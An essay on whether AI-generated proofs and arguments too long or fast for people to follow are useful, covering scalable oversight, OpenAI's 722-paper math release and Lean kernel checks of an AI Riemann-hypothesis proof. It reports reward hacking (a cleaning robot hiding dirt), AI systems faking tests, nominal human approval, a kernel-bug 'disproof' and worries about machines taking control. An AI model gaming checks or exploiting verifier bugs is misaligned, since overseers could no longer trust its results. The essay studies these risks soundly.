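# Would machines that argue faster than people can follow be useful to people?

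## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and scientific arguments faster than people can read them, and sometimes these are so long that nobody would finish them. Whether such work is useful to people who cannot follow its reasoning is a question about knowledge as much as about machines. People asked it long before any machine could do the work.

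The British mathematician Alan Turing came close to this question in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester that was also broadcast on BBC radio, according to Gonçalves (2023) in *Irony with a Point*. Turing asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider what would follow. He thought intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". He expected machines to outstrip human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control, because they would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". Gonçalves reads the lecture as satire of intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power, but he also argues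 that Turing believed in the machines. If so, the joke about employment contains a serious forecast that people would work full time at understanding machines and still fall steadily behind.

The American computer scientist Edward Fredkin imagined a wider gap than Turing, whose intellectuals at least have something to study. Pamela McCorduck recorded his scenario in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of artificial intelligence. Two AIs called Sam and George sit side by side so that they can exchange as much as possible. A person walks up, knocks on Sam and asks what the two are talking about. Sam answers "Things in general" because it has no way to tell the visitor. In the time the visitor takes to knock and ask the question, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. Fredkin concluded that machines and people would have very little communication,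 unless the machines chose to "condescend to talk to us about something that interests us".

### The sceptical argument

Neither passage ends with the claim that such machines would be useless. A sceptic can get there in three steps:

1. Machines will argue faster than people can follow.
2. People who cannot follow an argument cannot tell whether its conclusion is right.
3. A conclusion is of no use to people who cannot tell whether it is right.

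Therefore machines that argue in this way are of no use to people.

The first premise matters only if there is a deadline. A slow reader eventually catches up with a fast writer who stops, so the machine finishing first proves little. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), supplied a deadline in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build, but argued that they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is no longer relevant. For example, the driver of a fast car may hit a wall before he can react. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

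With Wiener's deadline added, the premise is that machines will produce arguments nobody can follow before someone has to act on the conclusion. This is more plausible for advice to shut down a reactor, which requires a quick decision, than for a theorem in pure mathematics, which people can usually take as long as they need to study.

The premise is that people who cannot follow an argument cannot tell whether its conclusion is right. This is true only if they have no other way to judge the conclusion. The premise is also vague about what "telling" requires. If it requires certainty, people can rarely tell whether anything is right, with or without machines. If it only requires doing better than chance, someone who cannot follow two rival arguments but picks the sound one nine times in ten can tell quite a lot.

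How well a person needs to be able to judge whether a conclusion is right depends on what they could gain or lose by acting on it. Suppose that acting on a right conclusion gains 10 units of whatever the person cares about, and that acting on a wrong one loses 90. If p is the probability that the conclusion is right, acting produces a gain on average only when 10p is greater than 90(1 − p), which means that p must be above 0.9. If a right conclusion instead gains 90 and a wrong one loses 10, p only needs to be above 0.1. So the claim that a conclusion is useless if people can't assess it looks strongest where mistakes do great harm and the person has no idea what p is, and weak where mistakes do little harm. An unconfirmed answer can be worth having as a tip about where to look, much as a detective can use an anonymous call.

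Even if all three premises are true, they support a narrower conclusion than the sceptic's, because they concern arguments that are too fast for people. A machine that produces those may also produce others at a pace people can follow, a possibility Fredkin allowed for.

Even if this argument fails completely, a separate worry remains. People who know for certain that a machine's conclusion is right may still get little out of it if nobody understands why it is right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) made this point in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, about the proof of that famous conjecture on prime numbers, which AI models had just produced in 17.4 million lines of computer code. He wrote that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which he expected to take years. Mathematicians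 want more from a proof than the assurance that a statement is true, but people who only want to use the statement may not share this complaint.

### Following, checking and deferring

A person *follows* an argument when they grasp each step and how the steps together support the conclusion. For example, a furniture shop orders 347 chairs at $286 each, and the owner works out the bill on paper by long multiplication. She multiplies 347 by 6, by 80 and by 200 to get 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400, then adds these to get $99,242. She is following the argument because she understands each multiplication and knows that the results add up to the full bill because 286 is 200 + 80 + 6.

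Her assistant no longer remembers why long multiplication works. He types each line of her working into a calculator, then the whole product, and gets her figures each time. He is *checking* her argument, which means using any procedure to establish that it is correct, whether or not one follows the argument.

Some checks are weaker than his. Bookkeepers used to "cast out nines" by adding up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remained. For the chairs, 347 comes down to 5 and 286 to 7. Their product, 35, comes down to 8, and so does 99,242. A mismatch would have proved that there was a mistake, but a match doesn't prove that the total is right, because 99,422, which has two digits swapped, would also pass.

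The owner's business partner pays $99,242 without looking at the paper or the calculator, because the firm's accountant entered that figure in the books. This is *deference*, which means accepting a conclusion because of who or what asserts it, without checking the argument. Deference can be sensible, since the accountant has a reputation to lose and the partner may have watched the books balance for twenty years. But because his confidence is in the accountant, it would be just as high if the accountant had mistyped this one figure.

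The assistant also defers to some extent, since he has to trust the calculator. But he trusts its general ability to multiply, which anyone can test on problems with known answers, and his procedure, unlike the partner's, would have exposed a mistake in this particular piece of working. Checks of long arguments nearly always rely in the end on some trust of the assistant's kind, so it matters a good deal how small the trusted thing is and how thoroughly people have tested it.

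Once we distinguish following an argument from checking it, the sceptic's second premise is that people who cannot follow an argument cannot check it either. The assistant is a counterexample for multiplication. It is much less clear what could do the calculator's job for an argument that runs to millions of lines, or for one about medicine or policy, where there are no agreed rules of calculation.

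### Approval without evaluation

Researchers in AI safety met the same difficulty in practice. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good outputs, and the rewards are only as good as the judgement behind them. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people could not judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced the problem with the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy a user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result closely. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the trainers rely on quick signs, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained only on visible dirt can earn its reward by pushing the mess under the rug.

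The user in this example lacks only time, since she knows what a clean office looks like. Later definitions do not assume that the user can recognise good work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) extends it to tasks "too complex for direct human understanding and verification". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own), notes that an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or outside the reviewer's expertise. An organisation can hire more reviewers if it is short of time, but hiring does not help if no available reviewer could judge the work, however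 long they had.

People may well run short of time to check AI output before it becomes too hard for them to understand. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts reach that point. Their example is AI research, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anyone who approves a program accepts the claim that it does what it should, even though a program does not look like an argument. By Anthropic's account, its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad request while a human supervised, corrected its course and approved the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a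 person can do all of this supervision without understanding the work. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who admits that he barely looks at raw code any more and thinks that his colleagues are coming to depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

Whether people can follow machines' arguments matters because many plans for keeping AI under control depend on a person's approval. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that issues joint statements, called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Such a rule protects people only if the person approving could notice a reason to refuse. If she cannot evaluate what she approves, her supervision is nominal and only adds some delay and a person to blame afterwards.

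Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and require those responsible to explain it without help from an AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. The team could divide this knowledge among its members, as long as some responsible human understood each key aspect. If the team failed, it would have to stop work on that piece until it could show the understanding it had lacked. Nobody would have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour more deeply than the industry in general can, though.

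"Meaningless" is too strong in general, because people can check a result without being able to explain how it was reached. The assistant with the calculator could not explain the method behind the bill for the chairs, but he can check the bill, so his approval is worth something. "Meaningless" is fair where no reliable check exists, as may often be the case with research code. Bodkin and colleagues list AI systems that fake tests among the things that inattentive reviewers could miss, and a faked test undermines the check that was supposed to replace reading the code.

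Researchers working on scalable oversight mostly look for better procedures, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. If one of these procedures works, a supervisor could do her job without following everything she approves. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using one in production.

How far mach­ines' arguments exceed what people can follow depends on their speed, length and difficulty, and rewriting them for human readers might close some of the gap. Formal proofs, debates between machines, wrong arguments whose error nobody can find, experiments with weak judges and direct tests of conclusions all bear on the claim that people who cannot follow an argument cannot tell whether it is right. The practice of trusting a source bears on a separate claim, that a conclusion is useless to people who cannot assess it. The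 worry about results that nobody understands comes after these, since it remains even if every premise of the sceptical argument is false.

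## Speed, length and difficulty

The sceptic's first premise, that machines will argue faster than people can follow, could refer to at least four different problems. A machine may produce arguments faster than anyone can keep up with. A single argument may be too long for anyone to finish, or its ideas may be too difficult. It may also use a notation that its readers never learned, which stops them even if the argument is short and simple. Slowing the machine down solves only the first problem.

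### What a slow recording would cure

Suppose that Sam and George, the two machines in Fredkin's story, talk exactly as people do but a million times faster, and that somebody has recorded them. Played at a millionth of its original speed, the recording is an ordinary conversation, and the visitor can follow any part of it. But one second of the original takes eleven and a half days to play, and one day takes more than 2,700 years, so he will not live long enough to hear it all.

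Slowing down a recording does little to make difficult material easier to understand. Someone who knows no algebraic geometry will not follow a graduate lecture on it at half speed. She could stop the recording and study the subject for five years, but then it would be the study that helped her, not the slower playback.

Extra time doesn't help with unfamiliar notation either. If the owner of the furniture shop had worked in binary, the notation computers use, she would have multiplied 101011011 by 100011110 instead of 347 by 286. Her working would be just as correct and its ideas no harder, but a partner who knows only decimal numbers couldn't follow it, however long he looked. He would need a translation, which many calculators can supply.

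A writer can often make an argument less difficult by making it longer. A proof for specialists leaves out the steps that specialists can fill in. A *formal proof* is written in a logical language so exact that a program can check every step. It leaves out nothing, so each step may be as easy as a line of long multiplication. But there may be millions of steps, and someone could understand every one without grasping how together they prove the theorem.

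### How long the reading would take

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a program has checked, has about 17 million lines. The reading speeds below are assumptions for a rough estimate. At ten seconds a line, reading the proof would take about 47,000 hours, or nearly 24 working years of 2,000 hours each. At one second a line, which is too fast to understand much, it would still take more than two working years. Prose is more compact than code because it leaves out routine steps. If a prose version ran to 60,000 pages, someone reading 20 pages every working day would need 3,000 days, or 12 years of 250 working days.

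Machines can write long proofs very quickly. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved in the 1990s. That is about 1.2 million lines a day, or 14 lines a second around the clock. A person who reads a line every ten seconds for eight hours gets through 2,880 lines a day, so keeping up would take about 410 people.

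If the machine carries on after the 11 days, a smaller group of readers may never catch up. Suppose p new pages appear each day, people read r pages a day, and B pages are unread at the start. After t days, B + (p − r)t pages are unread. If p is 100 and r is 20, the backlog grows by 80 pages a day, or 20,000 in a working year. Tripling the number of readers would raise r to 60, but the backlog would still grow by 40 pages a day. The formula does not include difficulty, so even easy arguments can go unread.

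The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that two leading mathematicians expect something like this in their own field. Terence Tao warned at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that proofs could go from being scarce to arriving faster than people can review them. Timothy Gowers fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously without any human community truly understanding it.

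A growing backlog is not always harmful, since nobody has ever read everything that mathematicians publish, and many new pages add little. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the same 1979 conjecture within a few hours of each other. Anyone who only wanted to know whether the conjecture was true needed just one of them. Readers who choose well can spend their time on the pages that matter most, and Tao expects that deciding which results matter will remain work for mathematicians. But readers would have to choose before reading, from the statement of a theorem or on a recommendation that might well come from a machine.

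### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, mathematicians received a large backlog when OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). There are more papers than problems because OpenAI grouped related papers into families. In theoretical computer science, for example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in 40 families. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

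Many of the papers came with code in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs). OpenAI said it had formalised 300 of the main results, equal to about 42% of the number of papers left after withdrawals (719), according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, put the share of papers with at least some Lean code at around 45%.

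A paper can come with Lean code that does not formally prove what the paper claims. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI published whatever code went with each paper and never claimed that the code always proved the paper's main result, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside a title could easily have assumed that it did.

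The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. As of mid-November, there had been no more withdrawals. Three is a small fraction of 722, but it reflects only the errors people had found, and few people had read most of the papers closely.

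Many mathematicians admired the results. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who produced the best of them, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, would win "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, The Straits Times, 2026). But people can admire a theorem without following its proof. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, apparently, almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human.

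They were hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Avigad and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about AI in mathematics, call most of the written proofs impenetrable and say many differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. Notation is therefore a more serious obstacle here than in the furniture shop, because a mathematician who cannot read Lean might rely on the prose as a translation, and the prose may not match the code.

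Henry Wilton, who cares about at least thirteen of the problems, expected that checking and digesting those proofs would take months, according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The number of pages alone does not explain his estimate. If the 722 papers average 60 pages, which is a guess, a hundred mathematicians who each read 20 pages a day would finish them all in about 22 working days. If one expert needs months for thirteen problems, either the ideas or the writing must slow him down to far below 20 pages a day.

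The release created deadlines in pure mathematics, which usually has few. A doctoral student who finds her thesis problem on the list must soon decide whether to continue with it. If the paper has no complete formal proof and specialists need months to check it, she must decide before anyone can tell her whether the problem is still open. The criticism may come too late for her, as it may for the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. According to Signal Desk, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described the options as reading work that may be wrong, waiting for others to read it, or waiting for a formal proof.

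### Faster minds and better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. The first can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The second is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. As an example of speed, Bostrom imagined a copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Human examiners could still read that thesis at their own pace, because a person could have written it. To illustrate quality, he compared people with other animals. A dog can't understand a contract however slowly its owner reads it out, and people might likewise be unable to follow a quality superintelligence's argument at any speed.

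Speed superintelligence therefore mainly produces the problems of rate and length, while quality superintelligence produces difficulty. But a fast mind can also produce difficulty if it keeps going, because it can build up ideas that no living person has learned. At a million times human speed, it would do more than a thousand years of work in a day. Its latest papers might be as strange to today's mathematicians as their papers would be to Archimedes. Archimedes was clever enough to learn modern mathematics with enough time and a good teacher, but even with both, a person might be unable to understand the work of a quality superintelligence.

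OpenAI's papers contain some evidence about which kind of difficulty people now face. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford said the results come from ingenious uses of existing techniques, according to Signal Desk. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometrical object with another, in the solutions to two very different problems. He told Proofs and Prompts that he was stunned. A very well-read person with unlimited patience might conceivably have found such arguments.

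The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks less familiar. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years and is married to Aaronson, sent him her first impressions on the evening of the release. She found a completely new code (a scheme for representing information) built by a strange recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". But many of her complaints are about the writing. The paper names earlier work without explaining why it applies, many citations are irrelevant, and the facts a reader needs are scattered. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for two properties of one component, it assembled the answer from claims throughout the paper.

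Bad writing and difficult ideas feel much the same to a reader who is stuck. One way to tell them apart is to have someone rewrite the argument well and see whether specialists can then follow it. If they still can't after serious study, the ideas themselves are probably difficult. Even an expert on the subject can't tell which is the problem after one evening with a badly written paper.

People have followed some machine arguments quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Within a week, according to The Decoder, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Avigad and colleagues single out this result as one of the few that the big laboratories handled well. So the first premise is true of some machine arguments and false of others, partly because of how companies write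 up and release their results.

### Dividing the reading

People could shorten the estimated reading times by sharing the work. At ten seconds a line, 240 readers could get through 17 million lines in about five weeks. Mathematicians have divided work this way before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills several hundred articles by about a hundred authors.

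But no one then follows the whole. Each of the 240 readers follows one part and defers to the other 239 about the rest. This can be good enough for checking if every part is right and the parts fit together, but readers can easily overlook the fit. The sign error in OpenAI's release was in one paper and invalidated a construction used in two others. A careful reader who took that construction on trust could have found every later step in either of those two papers correct. The new proof about which equations have solutions in fractions (Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers) is only 62 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that it depends on two other papers from the same release. Someone who reads just the 62 pages learns only that the theorem is true if those two papers are right.

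There may also be too few readers to share the work. Proofs and Prompts records that Xiaolei Wu looked at the group theory section and found almost all the major open problems in his field. The same specialists would therefore have to read most of those papers. The classification also had authors who understood their own articles and could answer questions about them, whereas a team dividing up a machine's argument could ask only the machine.

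### Reading only the result

Another reply is that people need to read only the machine's final output, not the discussion behind it. This cuts the reading enormously. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, each result would take between 50 and 1,000 hours to read. TechSpot reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents over 88 hours for its earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran the whole time, a person following them one at a time, as fast as each worked, would need 440 working years.

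For mathematics, the reply is right about the discussion. Dead ends are not part of a proof, so a proof a machine finds after a thousand failures is as good as one it finds at once. Similarly, the model's lack of progress on some 3,600 other problems does not affect the 372 results.

In other subjects, the results a machine discards can change how much its conclusion should be trusted. Suppose a machine tests 20 useless drugs, and each test has a 5% chance of making the drug look effective. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the machine reports only the success, its report may be short, clear and free of mistakes but still mislead anyone who does not know about the other 19 tests. A person who skips the discussion needs at least an accurate count of what the machine tried.

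Final results can also be too long to read. The 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis are the finished proof, without the earlier attempts. A reader could skip the proof and read only the theorem, but even that may take a while in Lean. In November 2026, according to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. At ten seconds a line, a reader would need about 28 hours to be sure what the formal statement means. Someone who reads only the theorem also needs another way to check whether the unread proof supports it.

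## Formal proofs checked by a program

Mathematicians can use a program to check a formal proof they cannot follow, much as the assistant in the furniture shop could use a calculator to check a multiplication he did not understand. This is the strongest counterexample to the sceptic's second premise, that people who cannot follow an argument cannot tell whether its conclusion is right. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, nobody could follow all of it, but within a day people had excellent evidence that it was correct.

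### What a proof assistant does

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. Here is a complete one:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, such as "the chairs have arrived" for p and "the bill is paid" for q. The part `h : p ∧ q` assumes a proof, called h, of "p and q". The statement to prove, "q and p", comes after the next colon, and its proof comes after the symbol `:=`. In Lean a proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, so `h.1` proves that the chairs have arrived and `h.2` proves that the bill is paid. The last line puts these two proofs in the opposite order.

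Lean checks the theorem by working out what each part of the last line proves and comparing it with what the statement requires. If the author had typed `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, Lean would reject it, because the first part would prove that the chairs have arrived, while the statement requires a proof that the bill is paid in that position. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, but each needs only a mechanical comparison.

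A part of Lean called the *kernel* makes these comparisons. Mathematicians rarely write out every step for it. They type short commands, which a much larger program expands into a full proof. Mistakes in the larger program do not matter much, because the kernel checks its output. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), calls the larger program "untrusted by design". In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Subramanian (2026) says that Lean suits mathematics done with AI because it separates a small trusted kernel from untrusted proofs. The kernel receives only a finished proof, so the author's reputation, motives and speed do not affect whether the proof passes.

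Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, all ordinary mathematical principles. One lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. Someone could cheat by declaring the theorem they want as a new axiom and then "proving" it in one line. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can catch this without reading the proof. In Lean, the word `sorry` marks an unfinished proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains, and the list also shows any use of it.

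Before AI could write long proofs, people had already used Lean to check a proof they did not fully understand, though its author could at least explain his argument. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his proofs. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin and his team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and had to make only minor corrections.

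### The release of the Riemann proof

Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the places where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. If true, the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

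On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one), and found no comments explaining the code. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. According to Maier, nobody could explain the whole argument as of 22 November.

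Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude. In his note he said that it was more than 250,000 pages long and that it would be inappropriate to publish something so unreadable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that three days later he admitted this figure was a "joke" and the real length was 60,000 pages.

People can check the code without trusting Alpöge. Anyone who had to take his word for the theorem would have had serious reasons to hesitate, because he did not understand all of the proof, he had joked about its length, and his employer's shares had started trading the day before.

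### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions on the Xena blog to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour. Human experts review Mathlib, which is Lean's main library of mathematics.

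The question about the statement was unusually easy to answer because Alpöge used the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib instead of writing his own. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted that version long before anyone had a proof.

Code compiles if Lean can process every file without an error, which can require a very large computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His machine ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Dozens of people reported compiling the Riemann proof and getting the same exported file, which contains the proof without the commands that generated it.

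Code that compiles may still prove the wrong theorem. For example, an author could redefine a familiar term deep inside the library so that a theorem that looks like the Riemann hypothesis means something much easier. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs found that this statement matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.

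The last danger is a bug in the kernel. To guard against this, the communities ran the exported file through several kernels written by different authors in different programming languages. They used the exported file because it cannot run code, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the check.

The MIT mathematician Sutherland kept a detailed public log of these checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A kernel called nanoda accepted the full proof after about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, called con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, whereas a human reader would need decades.

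Some runs produced no verdict at first. Older versions of two kernels could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A third kernel, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. None of these results was a rejection, but someone has to read the logs carefully to tell the difference.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, which seems to have been slightly premature. Maier reports that the kernel was still checking the export on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy was small, because the same kernel had by then accepted all 175,187 compiled files one by one. It mattered even less after 25 November, when Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem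 statements. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels he tried had accepted it by the next day.

Most people who now believe the theorem have not run any of these checks. They rely on people like Sutherland and on Rubinstein, who checked the original proof separately at the University of Waterloo. But anyone who doubts the theorem can run a check themselves. According to Sutherland's instructions, this requires a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory, and the fastest check takes less than four minutes on a machine with 64 threads.

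### What people still have to read

A kernel can check that a proof proves a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean compiles it.

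This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. A statement that is true for the wrong reason is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to repair the theorem by requiring a to be positive, but types a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem is true only because it no longer covers any cases. Every kernel would accept a very short proof of it, and anyone who looked only at the result might think that Fermat's Last Theorem had an easy proof.

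For the Riemann hypothesis, people have little to read. The statements of all five theorems in the release take up about twenty lines, according to *The Twenty Lines* on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI. The main statement is that whenever the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, the real part of s is ½.

The exception for 1 shows why people need to check even one line of a formal statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition gives it one, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first announced formal statement lacked the exception, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the artificial value had been 0, the function would have had a "zero" off the critical line, and the formal hypothesis would have been false without the exception.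 Since the value is not 0, the exception changes nothing.

Other statements are much longer once we count the definitions behind them. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard found that the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that fix what the theorem means. Reading those at ten seconds a line would take nearly 16 hours, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. Similarly, the statement of the Hodge conjecture needs the 10,000 lines behind it because Mathlib does not yet contain all the required definitions.

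Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that its statement of the theorem is right. But the proof is good evidence against only some mistakes. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a wrong definition had left one off, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But if a wrong definition made an entry on the list too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

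Artificial Wasteland audited its own pages, which included 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but AI agents then compared the files with the sentences describing them and found, among other problems, thirteen descriptions that claimed more than the files proved. This is one small website, and its auditors were themselves AI systems, but Buzzard found a similar problem in OpenAI's October release, where some of the code did not state the main theorem of the paper it came with.

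People therefore still have to understand the conclusion, though not the argument for it. This may take a lot of work for a new theorem about new objects, but it takes little for a famous conjecture that experts formalised years ago.

### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with help from AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. This bug was as serious as a kernel bug can be, because in principle someone could use a contradiction to prove any statement. According to de Moura, Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

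Nanoda, a second kernel, should have caught the false proof, but a week-old version of it had accepted the proof too because of an unrelated bug. Kumar believed this was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report about the nanoda bug. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system to search for further mistakes in the official kernel and found several, all of which nanoda caught. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel bugs that have been fixed could also affect exported proofs unless the user also ran an outside kernel.

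Suppose that each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in every thousand flawed proofs. If their failures are unrelated, both will accept only one flawed proof in a million. Using two kernels is therefore better protection against honest mistakes than against an author searching for a flawed proof that both accept, who needs only one suitable bug in each. The Collatz file shows that such a pair of bugs can exist. For this reason, the guidance in Lean's reference manual is to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and give them the strictest checks. This is mostly a precaution so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

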